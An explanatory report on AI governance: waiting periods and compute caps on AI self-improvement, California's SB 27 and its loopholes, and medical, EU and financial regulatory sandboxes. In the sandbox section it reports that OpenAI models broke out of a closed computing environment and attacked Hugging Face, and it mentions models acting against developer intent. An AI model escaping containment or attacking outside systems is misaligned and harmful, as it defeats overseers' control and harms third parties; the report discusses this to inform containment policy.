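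The European Union's first review covered about 1,000 substances. It began in the early 1990s, was due to finish in 2003 and ended in 2009. About 26% of the substances passed. Another 67% left the market because companies did not submit an application, submitted an incomplete one or withdrew it, and about 7% failed on the evidence. Putting the burden on companies clearly had an effect, but it removed unprofitable products as well as dangerous ones. A similar rule for AI would retire many old models that nobody wanted to pay to reassess.

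EU approvals of pesticide substances expire after a set period, but the Commission extends them if a decision on renewal is late for reasons beyond the company's control. The first approval of the weedkiller glyphosate was due to end in 2012, and the Commission extended it several times before renewing it in 2017. Regulators lacked the capacity to finish reviews on time, so extensions became routine. In 2025 an EU court ruled that such extensions could not be automatic. That December, the Commission proposed to drop fixed expiry dates for most substances and concentrate on selected reviews.

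It makes sense to treat delays by the AI developer differently from delays by the evaluators, as the EU does, but to limit extensions. If the developer submits its evidence late, its permission should freeze. If the evaluators are late, the developer should get one short extension. Any further extension should require a public decision with reasons, so that an official has to take responsibility for letting an unreviewed model continue.

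### Drug approvals just before the deadline

Deadlines can also affect the quality of a review. In return for industry fees, the FDA has accepted targets that include deciding on 90% of applications for new drugs within ten months. In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and colleagues published a study of whether drugs that the agency approved shortly before its deadline were less safe. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that 14% of these drugs later had severe safety problems, meaning a withdrawal or the strongest type of warning label, compared with 3% of other drugs.

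The FDA disputed the data. Carpenter admitted the study had left out four or five warnings, but said the agency's records had missed many too. The revised figures, for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005, were 15% of the 88 drugs near the deadline and 5% of the 226 others. The link remained, though the ratio fell from nearly five to three.

Those percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If four of the 13 had been counted wrongly, the difference would no longer be statistically significant by the usual standard. The deadline may also not be the cause, because reviewers probably take longer over drugs with worrying data, so more of the risky ones would reach the deadline even if nobody rushed. The study is a reason to watch for hurried decisions, but it does not prove that deadlines make drugs less safe.

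The FDA does not automatically approve a drug when it misses a review deadline, so reviewers under pressure could take longer. AI evaluators would have more reason to hurry if a model could proceed automatically once their time ran out, as OpenAI's plan for federal regulation would allow. An AI regulator could make rushed decisions easier to detect by publishing the date and deadline of each decision. Anyone could then repeat Carpenter's comparison, ideally with enough decisions that four errors in the data would not change the result.

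## Waiting periods and compute caps on AI development

An evaluator may take three months to assess a new model, and by then the developer may have used it to build the next one. A waiting period delays the use of a new model in AI research, while a compute cap limits the computing power a company can use for that research.

### Why some limits apply before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) gives several reasons not to treat an unreleased model as safe. Staff might misuse it, the model might act against its developer's intentions, or thieves might steal its weights. METR recommends that companies forecast a model's abilities before training it and test for dangerous abilities earlier.

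A model can also help build its successor faster by writing code, running experiments and producing training data. Delaying public release does not slow this recursive self-improvement, and it leaves outsiders with only older models to examine. In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, Brinton used METR's data on Anthropic to compare the company's internal and public models between late February and late September 2026. The internal models averaged about 5 points higher on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index. *Beware delaying public deployment* advises against holding back a release unless the developer also delays development and internal use.

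### When the clock starts and what it stops

Amodei's November essay outlines a federal law with risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He sees self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end is using models to write code that filters data, which AI companies have done for years. At the other is a model building its successor without any human involvement or understanding. He thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should attempt it.

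He proposes separating the two with a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, starts the waiting period when the developer files a hash (a short fingerprint calculated from the model's weights) with an auditor. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would start it only when the public can use the model.

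| Proposal | Clock starts | Length | What the company may not do | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own rule | End of training | 14 days | Use the model in research to improve future models | Other uses |
| Amodei's proposed law | End of training | 60 to 90 days at first | Use the model to make future frontier models more capable | Models that are not significantly more capable |
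| Wang | Filing of the hash | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | Use the model internally for anything but safety testing | Further training of the model, and emergencies |
| AI Futures Project | End of training | Perhaps 9 months | Use the model to conduct or assist AI research | Ideally testing, safety research and monitoring |
| Patel | Public release | At least 90 days | Use the model to build its successor | Uses other than building a successor |

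The end of training is hard to define, because developers often keep adjusting a model after the main training run. A company could declare a model finished, keep improving it during the wait, and then use the improved version without a further wait. Filing a hash of the weights prevents this, because changing even one weight produces a different hash, so the improved version would need its own filing and wait. The auditor can check which version the company is using without holding the weights.

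Wang would let developers keep training during the wait. If submitting a version for testing stopped training, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions. Better algorithms would also accumulate during the pause, and developers could apply them all as soon as training resumed.

A ban on all internal use of a model is easier to check than a ban on using it for AI research, because auditors only have to see whether anyone is using the model, not decide whether a particular piece of programming counts as research. The broader ban also keeps an untested model away from the company's own systems, though it prevents staff from using the model for harmless work such as accounting. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to recognise AI research with some practice, but it would drop the exemptions for other work if they proved too complicated or too easy to abuse.

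Under Wang's scheme, a family of models would have to wait only if at least one version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident, for instance to counter a model already causing damage.

Patel's amendment would give outsiders 90 days to find problems before a model helped to build another. It would also give a company a reason to release a dangerous model sooner, because the 90 days would start only at release. If the model was too dangerous to release, the company could never use it to build a successor. Brinton, who would allow only publicly released models to be used for AI research but would not add a waiting period, would probably count that as a benefit. A model with strong cyber abilities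 is a hard case for both proposals, because releasing it only to selected defenders may be safest, and then neither the public nor most researchers would see it.

### How much delay a waiting period buys

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effects. In the median estimates, which come from wide ranges, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement.

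Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model to estimate how long waiting periods would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is only two to three times as long as the wait because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposal would not provide the extra year or two he hoped pacing might provide. Their agreement with Lifland is weak confirmation because both relied on the same model of how AI research accelerates.

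The faster AI progresses, the further the previous model falls behind the newest one. Using the same formula as for review intervals, the table divides the newest model's time horizon by that of a model that finished training one waiting period earlier. A figure of 2 means the newest model can handle tasks twice as long.

| Waiting period | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every month |
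|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 60 days | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 9 months | 4.8 | 23 | 512 |

At today's pace, a 14-day wait hardly changes the tools that researchers use. A nine-month wait is already a serious handicap and would become a severe one if progress sped up. That handicap would itself slow progress, so the figures on the right would probably not last.

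A waiting period also gives evaluators time to test a model, but 14 days is short for that. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's code of practice, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most severe risks. Fourteen calendar days contain about ten business days, half that minimum. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025 and spent three weeks testing it. Evaluators could start earlier on unfinished versions, but those might behave differently from the final model.

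### Anthropic's six-week delay

Alongside the 14-day rule, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company wants the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic had already reassigned dozens of people from capability research to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay and that it would continue if progress was unsatisfactory in January.

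The Straits Times reported that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but the fixes are at least a concrete result of the extra time.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in Lifland's modelling, postponing one pretraining run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, a figure he thinks is slightly too low. Both can be right, because Anthropic may lose customers by launching late while its researchers keep running experiments and improving algorithms with the models they have. The delay makes more sense as time for security work than as a way to slow AI progress.

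### Dividing up a company's compute

A compute cap restricts research more directly. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring each frontier company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% to do safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research. The company could still earn revenue from most of its compute.

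The publication rule exists because an auditor would struggle to separate safety research from capability research, and much work is both. A company that had to publish its results and code would gain little by disguising capability research as safety research, since it would pay for the computing while its competitors shared the benefit. But researchers might then avoid using the company's best code in their experiments, making the results less relevant to its actual models. The group would allow some exceptions, such as for code that revealed a model's design. It would start with a safety minimum of about 5% and raise it only if the arrangement worked.

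The group modelled this policy as starting once AI could fully automate software engineering. The group also assumed that the published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute, so the effective cap was 10%. Larsen and Dean estimate that a looser cap of 15% would cause a year's delay, which is several times the delay Lifland expects from a 60- to 90-day wait, though the two estimates do not measure quite the same thing.

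Such estimates depend on how much AI progress needs compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a simple theory in which researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Under this theory, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon. The theory excludes the possibility that many supporters of caps fear most, which is that AI could rapidly improve its own software without more compute.

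Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute was needed to develop 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the improvements that took significant resources, the compute needed doubled every year. Many of the others needed little compute, and he doubted that caps alone would slow such innovation dramatically. However, the caps he considered limited the size of each research project. A cap on a company's total research compute would also limit how many projects it could run at once and how many AI agents could work on them.

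Another weakness of a percentage cap is that it reduces research compute only once. If a company had to cut research from half of its compute to 5%, and its total compute tripled every year, research compute would fall by a factor of ten but return to its old level after about 2.1 years. To prevent this, a regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage as companies built more data centres.

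### Early progress and late progress

The AI Futures Project expects a compute cap to slow progress most while AI is less capable, and a waiting period to slow it most once AI is more capable. As a simplified example, suppose that one stage of AI progress would normally take 12 months and a later, more automated stage would take one month. If a cap makes each stage take three times as long, it adds 24 months to the first and only two to the second. A nine-month waiting period would slow the first stage only moderately, because nine-month-old models would still be useful. It would slow the second stage more, because researchers would be using models from before most of the recent progress.

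A delay late in AI development is probably worth more, because the risks are higher and more capable AI could help with safety research. But a delay that starts early takes effect before anything goes wrong. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates compute caps as equal to or slightly better than waiting periods, and favours combining them if politics allows. The cap would slow AI immediately, and the waiting period would limit a later acceleration.

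Amodei, by contrast, is more interested in letting the government block models that become dangerous before their safeguards are ready. Lifland supports giving the government that power but doubts that anyone can yet assess the risks well enough to avoid contested decisions. A limit set as a percentage of compute or a number of days is cruder, but an auditor can check compliance without agreeing with the company about how dangerous a model is.

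### California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which includes both waiting periods and compute caps. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, are sponsoring the bill, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Lifland and colleagues, who have advised the Secure AI Project on the bill, analysed it in detail.

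The two main limits apply to a "very large frontier developer". To qualify, a company must have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, counting compute and staff pay. It must also have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reported that the bill targets five companies.

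| Provision | What the bill requires | What remains blank |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | A maximum share of compute for frontier AI research and development, including training, experiments and AI agents | The percentage |
| Waiting period | No internal use of a frontier model to automate frontier AI research for a set time after its weights last changed | The length |
| Fines | Up to $1 million or a share of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day | The share of revenue |

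Both limits would start on 1 April 2027. During the waiting period, a company could still train the model, evaluate it, sell access to customers and use it for safety and security. It could not use the model's output to materially improve the design or training of frontier models. The waiting period would restart whenever the weights changed, so a company could not keep improving a model during the wait and then use the latest version for this purpose without waiting again.

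From July 2027 the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could limit the pace of AI progress in other ways or set a minimum share of compute for safety. Data Governance Signal reports that the office would first have to make findings and consider less burdensome options. Companies would publish monthly reports on how they divided their compute. Independent verification of these reports would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator could not audit them before then.

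Only the attorney general could enforce the law, by seeking fines or court orders, and there would be no criminal penalties. The smallest company covered would spend more than $2.7 million a day on research, so a fine of $1 million a day might not change its behaviour. Whether the fines deter anyone will therefore depend largely on the missing revenue percentage.

According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, the legislature has not yet considered the bill, and its session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. California laws normally take effect in the January after they pass. To take effect in April, SB 27 would have to pass as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in each house. Congress could also intervene. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a draft federal bill that would override state laws on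 AI model development for three years, but nobody has formally introduced it.

Even an April start might be late. Lifland and colleagues, and others in their group, give median forecasts between May 2027 and later that year for AI that fully automates AI research. They call a year's delay from SB 27 quite optimistic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, also cites the short time that may remain. He endorses the bill, but says he would not have endorsed one like it a year earlier because he would have feared that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively.

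### Ways round the limits

The two main limits cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company could do its research with smaller ones. If the waiting period is nine months and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a new model just below the limit could match a nine-month-old model trained with about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If efficiency rose 30-fold a year, it could match one trained with about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The exemption would weaken the waiting period most when AI was advancing fastest. Lifland and colleagues think algorithms are probably already improving fast enough for new small models to beat the older models allowed after a wait of several months.

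Legislators could fix this by replacing the compute floor with a capability floor like Wang's, which would exempt models too weak to matter. This wouldn't burden small companies, because the bill already applies only to companies that spend more than $1 billion. The spending test needs the same correction, because it counts only research on models above 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that switched to smaller models might escape the law altogether.

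A company could also have others do the work. Under SB 27, a start-up could use a large developer's newest model for AI research with no waiting period, and the start-up's compute would not count towards the large developer's cap. The AI Futures Project would prohibit frontier companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. Auditors could check for violations, and whistleblowers could report them. Stopping ideas from spreading is harder, since the large developer could buy the start-up or hire its researchers.

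Companies that know a limit is coming could also stockpile data by having their best models generate large amounts of training data beforehand. They can accumulate computers in a similar way. If the government suddenly raises the share of compute that a company may use for research from 15% to 60%, the company can quadruple its research compute. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit leads to faster progress afterwards only if companies can largely catch up with where they would have been, and either the limit ends suddenly or companies evade it. A regulator could reduce this danger by raising the cap in small steps. Stockpiled data is harder to control, although it loses value as newer models produce better data.

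The measurement of compute is another weak point, because SB 27 counts arithmetic operations and lets each developer choose how to count them. Many chips perform about twice as many operations per second when they use less precise numbers. Suppose a company uses identical chips to serve customers with low-precision arithmetic and to do research with high-precision arithmetic. If research gets 26% of the chips' time, it accounts for only about 15% of the operations, so the company would meet a 15% cap. Requiring all developers to count hours of chip use, weighted by how powerful each chip is, would leave less room for this.

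These loopholes support Leicht's complaint that companies can game input limits fairly easily. Several are drafting errors that the legislature could correct in a few sentences, but even a well-drafted cap would not measure risk. A careful company using 20% of its compute for research may pose less risk than a reckless one using 4%, yet the cap restricts only the careful one. For that reason, the AI Futures Project would eventually prefer a limit on estimated risk, such as 1% a month. It sees compute caps as a measure governments could introduce sooner, with auditors counting chips while others learn to assess risk.

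## How regulatory sandboxes for AI work

A company enters a regulatory sandbox only if it applies, whereas a compute cap would bind every company above a certain size. Many applicants have a product that existing rules fit badly. One example is TORTUS, a product from the British company Tortus AI that listens to medical consultations and writes the doctor's notes. If it began to suggest diagnoses in the notes, it might count as a higher-risk medical device and need stricter checks.

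### One product's path through a sandbox

In 2025 Tortus AI applied to the AI Airlock, a sandbox for medical AI at the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes each step.

Applications closed on 14 July 2025 after three weeks. The MHRA received 51, each describing a regulatory problem that the developer wanted to explore. Agency staff checked eligibility and interviewed a shortlist. In September, a board that included doctors, officials and academics approved seven products. Over the next few months, Tortus AI and the agency's staff wrote a test plan together.

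Testing began around the turn of the year. The company tried TORTUS in a controlled digital environment and in a "shadow run" under real-world conditions, where its output could not affect anyone's care. MHRA staff advised the company as results came in. In February 2026 doctors, regulators and patient representatives discussed the product at a workshop. The company finished its tests and analysis in the spring and wrote a report.

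In the shadow run, about 39% of real-world notes showed signs of content outside the product's stated purpose when no safeguards were active, compared with 20% when they were. One safeguard, which blocks attempts to manipulate the model, worked well in the controlled tests but made no significant difference in the shadow run, because real users were not trying to manipulate the model. Another, which removes invented content, worked in both settings and so probably accounts for most of the improvement.

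If a sandbox controls access to the market, the regulator then decides whether the product meets the full rules or has to be withdrawn. The AI Airlock is meant to find gaps in the rules and does not control market access. Tortus AI still has to comply with ordinary device law. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* states that the companies carried out all the virtual and real-world testing themselves, so the results are weaker evidence than an independent assessment would be.

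### Containing a product or exempting it

The word "sandbox" covers two arrangements with opposite effects on the pace of deployment. In a containment sandbox, a regulator lets a company offer a product with uncertain risks to a few people under supervision, and the company may not sell it more widely until the results are in. In an exemption sandbox, the regulator suspends rules that would have delayed or blocked a product, so that people get it sooner. A containment sandbox slows deployment only if the company cannot lawfully release the product to everyone without joining it.

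A single trial can both relax a rule and add a safeguard. In January 2026 Utah let a start-up called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor's decision, but required doctors to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without an error would show only that the error rate was probably below 1.2%. The review could catch a common fault, but after that the state would depend on monitoring to find rare ones.

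European governments also use the term "sandbox" for both exemption and containment. On 4 December 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced non-binding common principles for sandboxes in all fields. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that companies in a sandbox may receive temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, and that governments should have procedures to stop experiments that could cause harm. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes the European Commission's original proposal as "a quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification", which is closer to exemption than to containment.

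### The EU's AI sandboxes

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, which it may set up alone, share with other countries or provide by joining an existing sandbox. The original deadline was 2 August 2026. The Regulatory Review reports that only one of the 27 countries had a working sandbox in May 2026, when negotiators agreed to a delay. The amending law moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. It appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

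Sources differ slightly on how many sandboxes are running. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) cites an August 2025 count that found only Spain's, while artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* describes Denmark's as operational too. The two may differ on what counts as a sandbox under the Act, but by either count most countries had none running.

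The new deadline leaves little time before the Act's main duties apply. An authority has three months to decide on an application, so a company that applied on 2 August 2027 might not get an answer until early November. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. That would leave the company about a month to use the sandbox before it had to comply. Makers of AI built into other products have until August 2028, so they could benefit more.

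The Commission must also adopt detailed common rules on how sandboxes select, supervise and release participants. It prepared a draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (European Commission, 2025), and the EU's data protection supervisor commented on it in March 2026 (EDPS, 2026). In April, the Parliament's researchers noted that the Commission had still not adopted the rules. National authorities therefore had to plan their sandboxes without knowing the final requirements.

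In an EU sandbox, the company and the authority agree on a plan that sets out the trial's objectives, conditions, methods and timetable. According to the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the company receives guidance during the trial and an exit report afterwards. The bodies that check whether its product complies with the Act must take the report "positively into account" and speed up their checks to a reasonable extent, but the report does not replace those checks. Small companies usually take part for free.

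The main legal benefit is that authorities cannot fine a company for breaking the AI Act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection extends to other laws only if the authorities responsible for them helped supervise the trial. The company remains liable to anyone it harms. For example, if a recruitment tool in a sandbox unlawfully rejected applicants because of their age, the authority might be unable to fine the developer under the AI Act, but the applicants could still seek compensation under ordinary liability law.

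An EU sandbox can include tests on real people, but the Act does not set a maximum number of participants or a fixed time limit for them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*, the authority must agree safeguards with the company and choose a period that suits the project's complexity and scale, and it may extend that period. The authority can suspend a test, or end a company's participation, if nothing else would adequately reduce a serious risk.

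The rules for real-world tests outside a sandbox are more specific. As adopted in 2024, they generally require an approved test plan, informed consent from the people involved, and a way to reverse or disregard the system's output. A test may last up to six months and be extended once, by up to six more. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox* records that provisions widening access to such testing took effect on 2 August 2026.

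How much an EU sandbox limits exposure to a product therefore depends on the plan for the trial. An authority could limit a trial to 500 volunteers for three months, or accept a vague plan with many thousands of users. If the goal is to limit exposure, the Commission's common rules should require every plan to state a maximum number of users and the evidence that would justify raising it.

### Shopping for a lenient country

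The European Parliament's researchers worry that differences in national budgets will lead to uneven supervision, and that companies will choose the least strict sandbox. The amended Act requires participation in any member state's sandbox to have the same legal effects throughout the EU, so a company could get an exit report from a lenient authority and use it to support an assessment elsewhere.

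Outsiders would also find it hard to detect leniency. The Commission may read an exit report only if the company agrees, and the report can be published only if both the company and the national authority agree. Authorities must publish annual reports, or extracts from them, but an authority that supervised its trials poorly might report few incidents because it had noticed few. Letting the Commission read every exit report, with protection for trade secrets, would make it easier to compare authorities' standards.

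Companies have limited reason to seek a lenient regulator, because a sandbox exit report does not guarantee approval and the regulator cannot protect them from claims for damages. Some may prefer a demanding authority with expert staff who can help them prepare for the full rules. Companies that mainly want to avoid fines or impress investors are the most likely to seek leniency.

### Eleven products in the AI Airlock

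The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has worked with AI developers for longer than most EU authorities. It announced its AI Airlock sandbox in May 2024 and received about 40 applications for the pilot, according to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). It chose five products, but one company became insolvent and dropped out. The second phase covered TORTUS and six others.

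| Product | What it does | Main finding or question |
|---|---|---|
| AutoImpression (pilot) | Summarises radiology reports | An AI judge may repeat the errors of the AI it is checking |
| SmartGuideline (pilot) | Answers doctors' questions from official guidelines | No invented answers in 436 questions, against 23 from a baseline model |
| OncoFlow (pilot) | Organises cancer records and matches patients to treatments | Regulators, doctors and patients need different explanations |
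| FAMOS (pilot) | Monitors other medical AI in hospitals | Staff at one of two hospital sites relied too heavily on the AI |
| Nu & Aegis | Supports and monitors people losing weight | Harmless features can together amount to a medical device |
| Safe Summarisation | Drafts hospital discharge summaries | A plan agreed in advance can block updates that fail set checks |
| Eye2Gene | Helps detect genetic eye disease | With few patients, a real decline in performance is hard to recognise |
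| DeepX AI | Sorts skin lesions by urgency | Good average results can hide poor results for some skin tones |
| PANProfiler Colorectal | Analyses bowel cancer slides | It was unclear when an improved version would need a new review |
| Octopath | Analyses tissue slides for several cancers | It found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists, so their judgement may be a poor benchmark |

Small trials leave considerable uncertainty even when the results are good. SmartGuideline gave 436 answers without inventing anything, which puts the upper bound on its error rate at about 1 in 145 if the questions were independent and typical of real use. This result is still useful, because the baseline model invented something in about 1 answer in 19. But a hospital system whose staff asked 10,000 questions a day could not rule out dozens of invented answers daily.

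The AI Airlock team also did not examine the products' technical files or the datasets that companies used for their tests during the pilot. Philips did not assess the clinical accuracy of AutoImpression's summaries because time was short. MHRA considered this acceptable because it was exploring regulatory problems, but a sandbox that decided whether a product could be released would need stronger evidence.

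Having a person check the AI's work is a common safeguard, but workshop participants noted that doctors might check less carefully over time when a product is as reliable as TORTUS, which scored 0.989 out of 1 for precision in real-world testing. The remaining errors would then be more likely to reach patients. A pilot of only a few weeks could easily miss this change, so MHRA suggests monitoring signs such as how long users spend reviewing the output and how much they edit it.

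The second phase also produced a possible way for regulators to handle frequent updates, called a predetermined change control plan. A developer and its assessor agree in advance which changes the developer may make, what tests each change must pass and how to restore the earlier version. Safe Summarisation's plan, for example, covers giving the model new instructions and replacing the underlying model. If the new version produces too many invented statements, the change cannot go ahead. Draft UK legislation published in 2026 would give such plans legal status, except for the lowest-risk devices.

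This approach would also suit staged deployment of other AI, but the plan has to cover changes in how people use a product. DeepX AI's developer considered gradually reducing how often doctors had to confirm its output. Patients would then depend more on the model being right, even though the model itself had not changed. A rule that required new tests only after retraining would not cover this change.

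The AI Airlock is small and slow compared with the AI industry. Eleven products completed it over two phases. The second phase took about 11 months from the close of applications to the main report, and technical experts thought the testing alone should last 6 to 12 months. Participants praised the discussions but wanted more of the findings to become formal guidance. The third phase, which MHRA launched on 6 October 2026, allows longer tests and focuses on monitoring products after release, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock*.

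### The SANDBOX Act

In September 2025, US senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would create an exemption sandbox for AI companies. A company could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify a federal regulation that hindered its product. The company would have to explain the product's benefits and risks, and how it would reduce the risks. The agency responsible for the regulation would review the request, but if the agency missed the deadline, the White House office would assume it had no objection.

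Under the bill, a waiver would last two years and could be renewed four times, for up to ten years. The company would have to report certain incidents, including harm to health or safety and economic damage, within 72 hours, compared with the usual 15 days under California's SB 53. But the bill sets no general cap on users, so many people could be harmed before a report is due. A product with 100 million sessions a day that harmed someone once in a million sessions would cause about 300 harms in 72 hours.

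The Cato Institute supports a federal sandbox, but libertarians see a waiver as only a partial remedy because it helps firms that have the time and lawyers to apply, while their competitors still have to follow the rule. If a trial shows that a rule does no good, they think Congress or the agency should remove it for everyone.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, objects that the bill would let AI companies escape federal protections for years, with a White House office deciding who qualifies. The default for agencies that miss the deadline strengthens this objection, because an understaffed agency could lose its say over a safety rule by not finishing its review in time, and companies would have an incentive to apply when agencies were busiest.

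The risk depends on which rules the government waives. Suspending a requirement to keep paper records would probably endanger nobody and might show that the requirement was pointless. Suspending a safety test could harm users, because the test may be the only thing preventing a faulty product from reaching them. As introduced, the bill would speed up deployment. It would be easier to defend if each safety waiver capped the number of users and lapsed unless the company showed good results, which would make the bill work partly as a containment sandbox.

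### Can a sandbox hold a general-purpose model?

A sandbox plan normally starts from what a product is for. The MHRA calls this the product's intended purpose, and uses it to decide which rules apply and what evidence the developer needs. A general-purpose model is not limited to one purpose. Its users may ask for medical advice, computer code or help with a tax return, and nobody can list every use in advance.

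The AI Airlock results suggest that the problem arises even in narrow products built on these models. TORTUS was built for one task, and about a fifth of its notes still showed signs of straying from it with safeguards on. The weight-loss product showed that combinations of features matter too, so a regulator could approve every feature separately and still miss a dangerous combination. A product with 20 features has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

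EU law limits sandboxes to AI systems, meaning finished products, rather than the models inside them. The EU's AI Office may run a sandbox for products whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for certain other systems. It must give priority to small and medium-sized companies, few of which train frontier models. Such a sandbox could help a start-up test a specialised assistant, but it would probably seldom involve the models with the most dangerous abilities.

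A regulator could instead limit what the model can do and how many people can use it, without listing the uses. For example, an AI agent might begin with 5,000 users, a small spending limit and no power to change outside systems without a person's approval. The regulator could raise each limit separately as evidence came in. This resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's hard quota. The regulator would still need to decide in advance which kinds of harm to look for, and a trial this small would probably miss rare ones.

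The limits would also need technical enforcement. Engineers call a closed computing environment a "sandbox", and the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had broken out of one. A legal agreement to admit only 5,000 users would not stop a model that could reach the internet and act there without permission. A containment sandbox for a frontier model would therefore need secure computers and independent monitoring before the first user joined.

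In the EU and the United States, a frontier developer can generally release a model to the public without first completing a supervised trial. Even a well-designed sandbox of this kind would therefore slow frontier deployment only if a law required developers to complete such a trial before release.

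## What financial sandboxes have achieved

Finance has the longest record of regulatory sandboxes. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) accepted its first group of firms in 2016, partly because financial technology (fintech) start-ups struggled to raise money while investors were unsure how the rules would apply to these firms. Researchers have since tested whether the sandbox helped firms find investors, but they know much less about whether it protected customers.

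### Ten years of the FCA's sandbox

In the FCA's sandbox, a case officer helps each firm understand the rules and design a test with a limited number of real customers. The FCA may grant temporary permission for activities that need authorisation. Early tests lasted six months, after which the firm reported its results and could apply for permanent authorisation.

The FCA agrees the limits of each test with the firm. In 2017 it described the tests as "short-term and small-scale", according to Central Banking's *FCA regulatory sandbox success paves way for new firms to enter*. Firms must have safeguards for customers and a way to compensate them, but the FCA does not insure customers against losses.

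The FCA admitted firms in groups called cohorts until 2021, and since then firms have been able to apply at any time. The FCA (2026) released the numbers of applications and acceptances in response to a freedom of information request.

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohorts 1 to 5 (2016–2019) | 375 | 131 | 35% |
| Cohorts 6 and 7 (2020–2021) | 126 | 35 | 28% |
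| After the cohorts, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| January to December 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

Some recent applications may still be awaiting a decision. In the latest year, applications nearly tripled, while the FCA accepted about as many firms as before. According to *Theme 4*, the FCA's page of performance data, the regulator gives priority to firms that are ready for a live test and can apply for authorisation within three months. The most common reasons for refusal were that the applicant did not need the FCA's support (59%) and that its product was not a genuine innovation (58%), and many applicants were refused for both.

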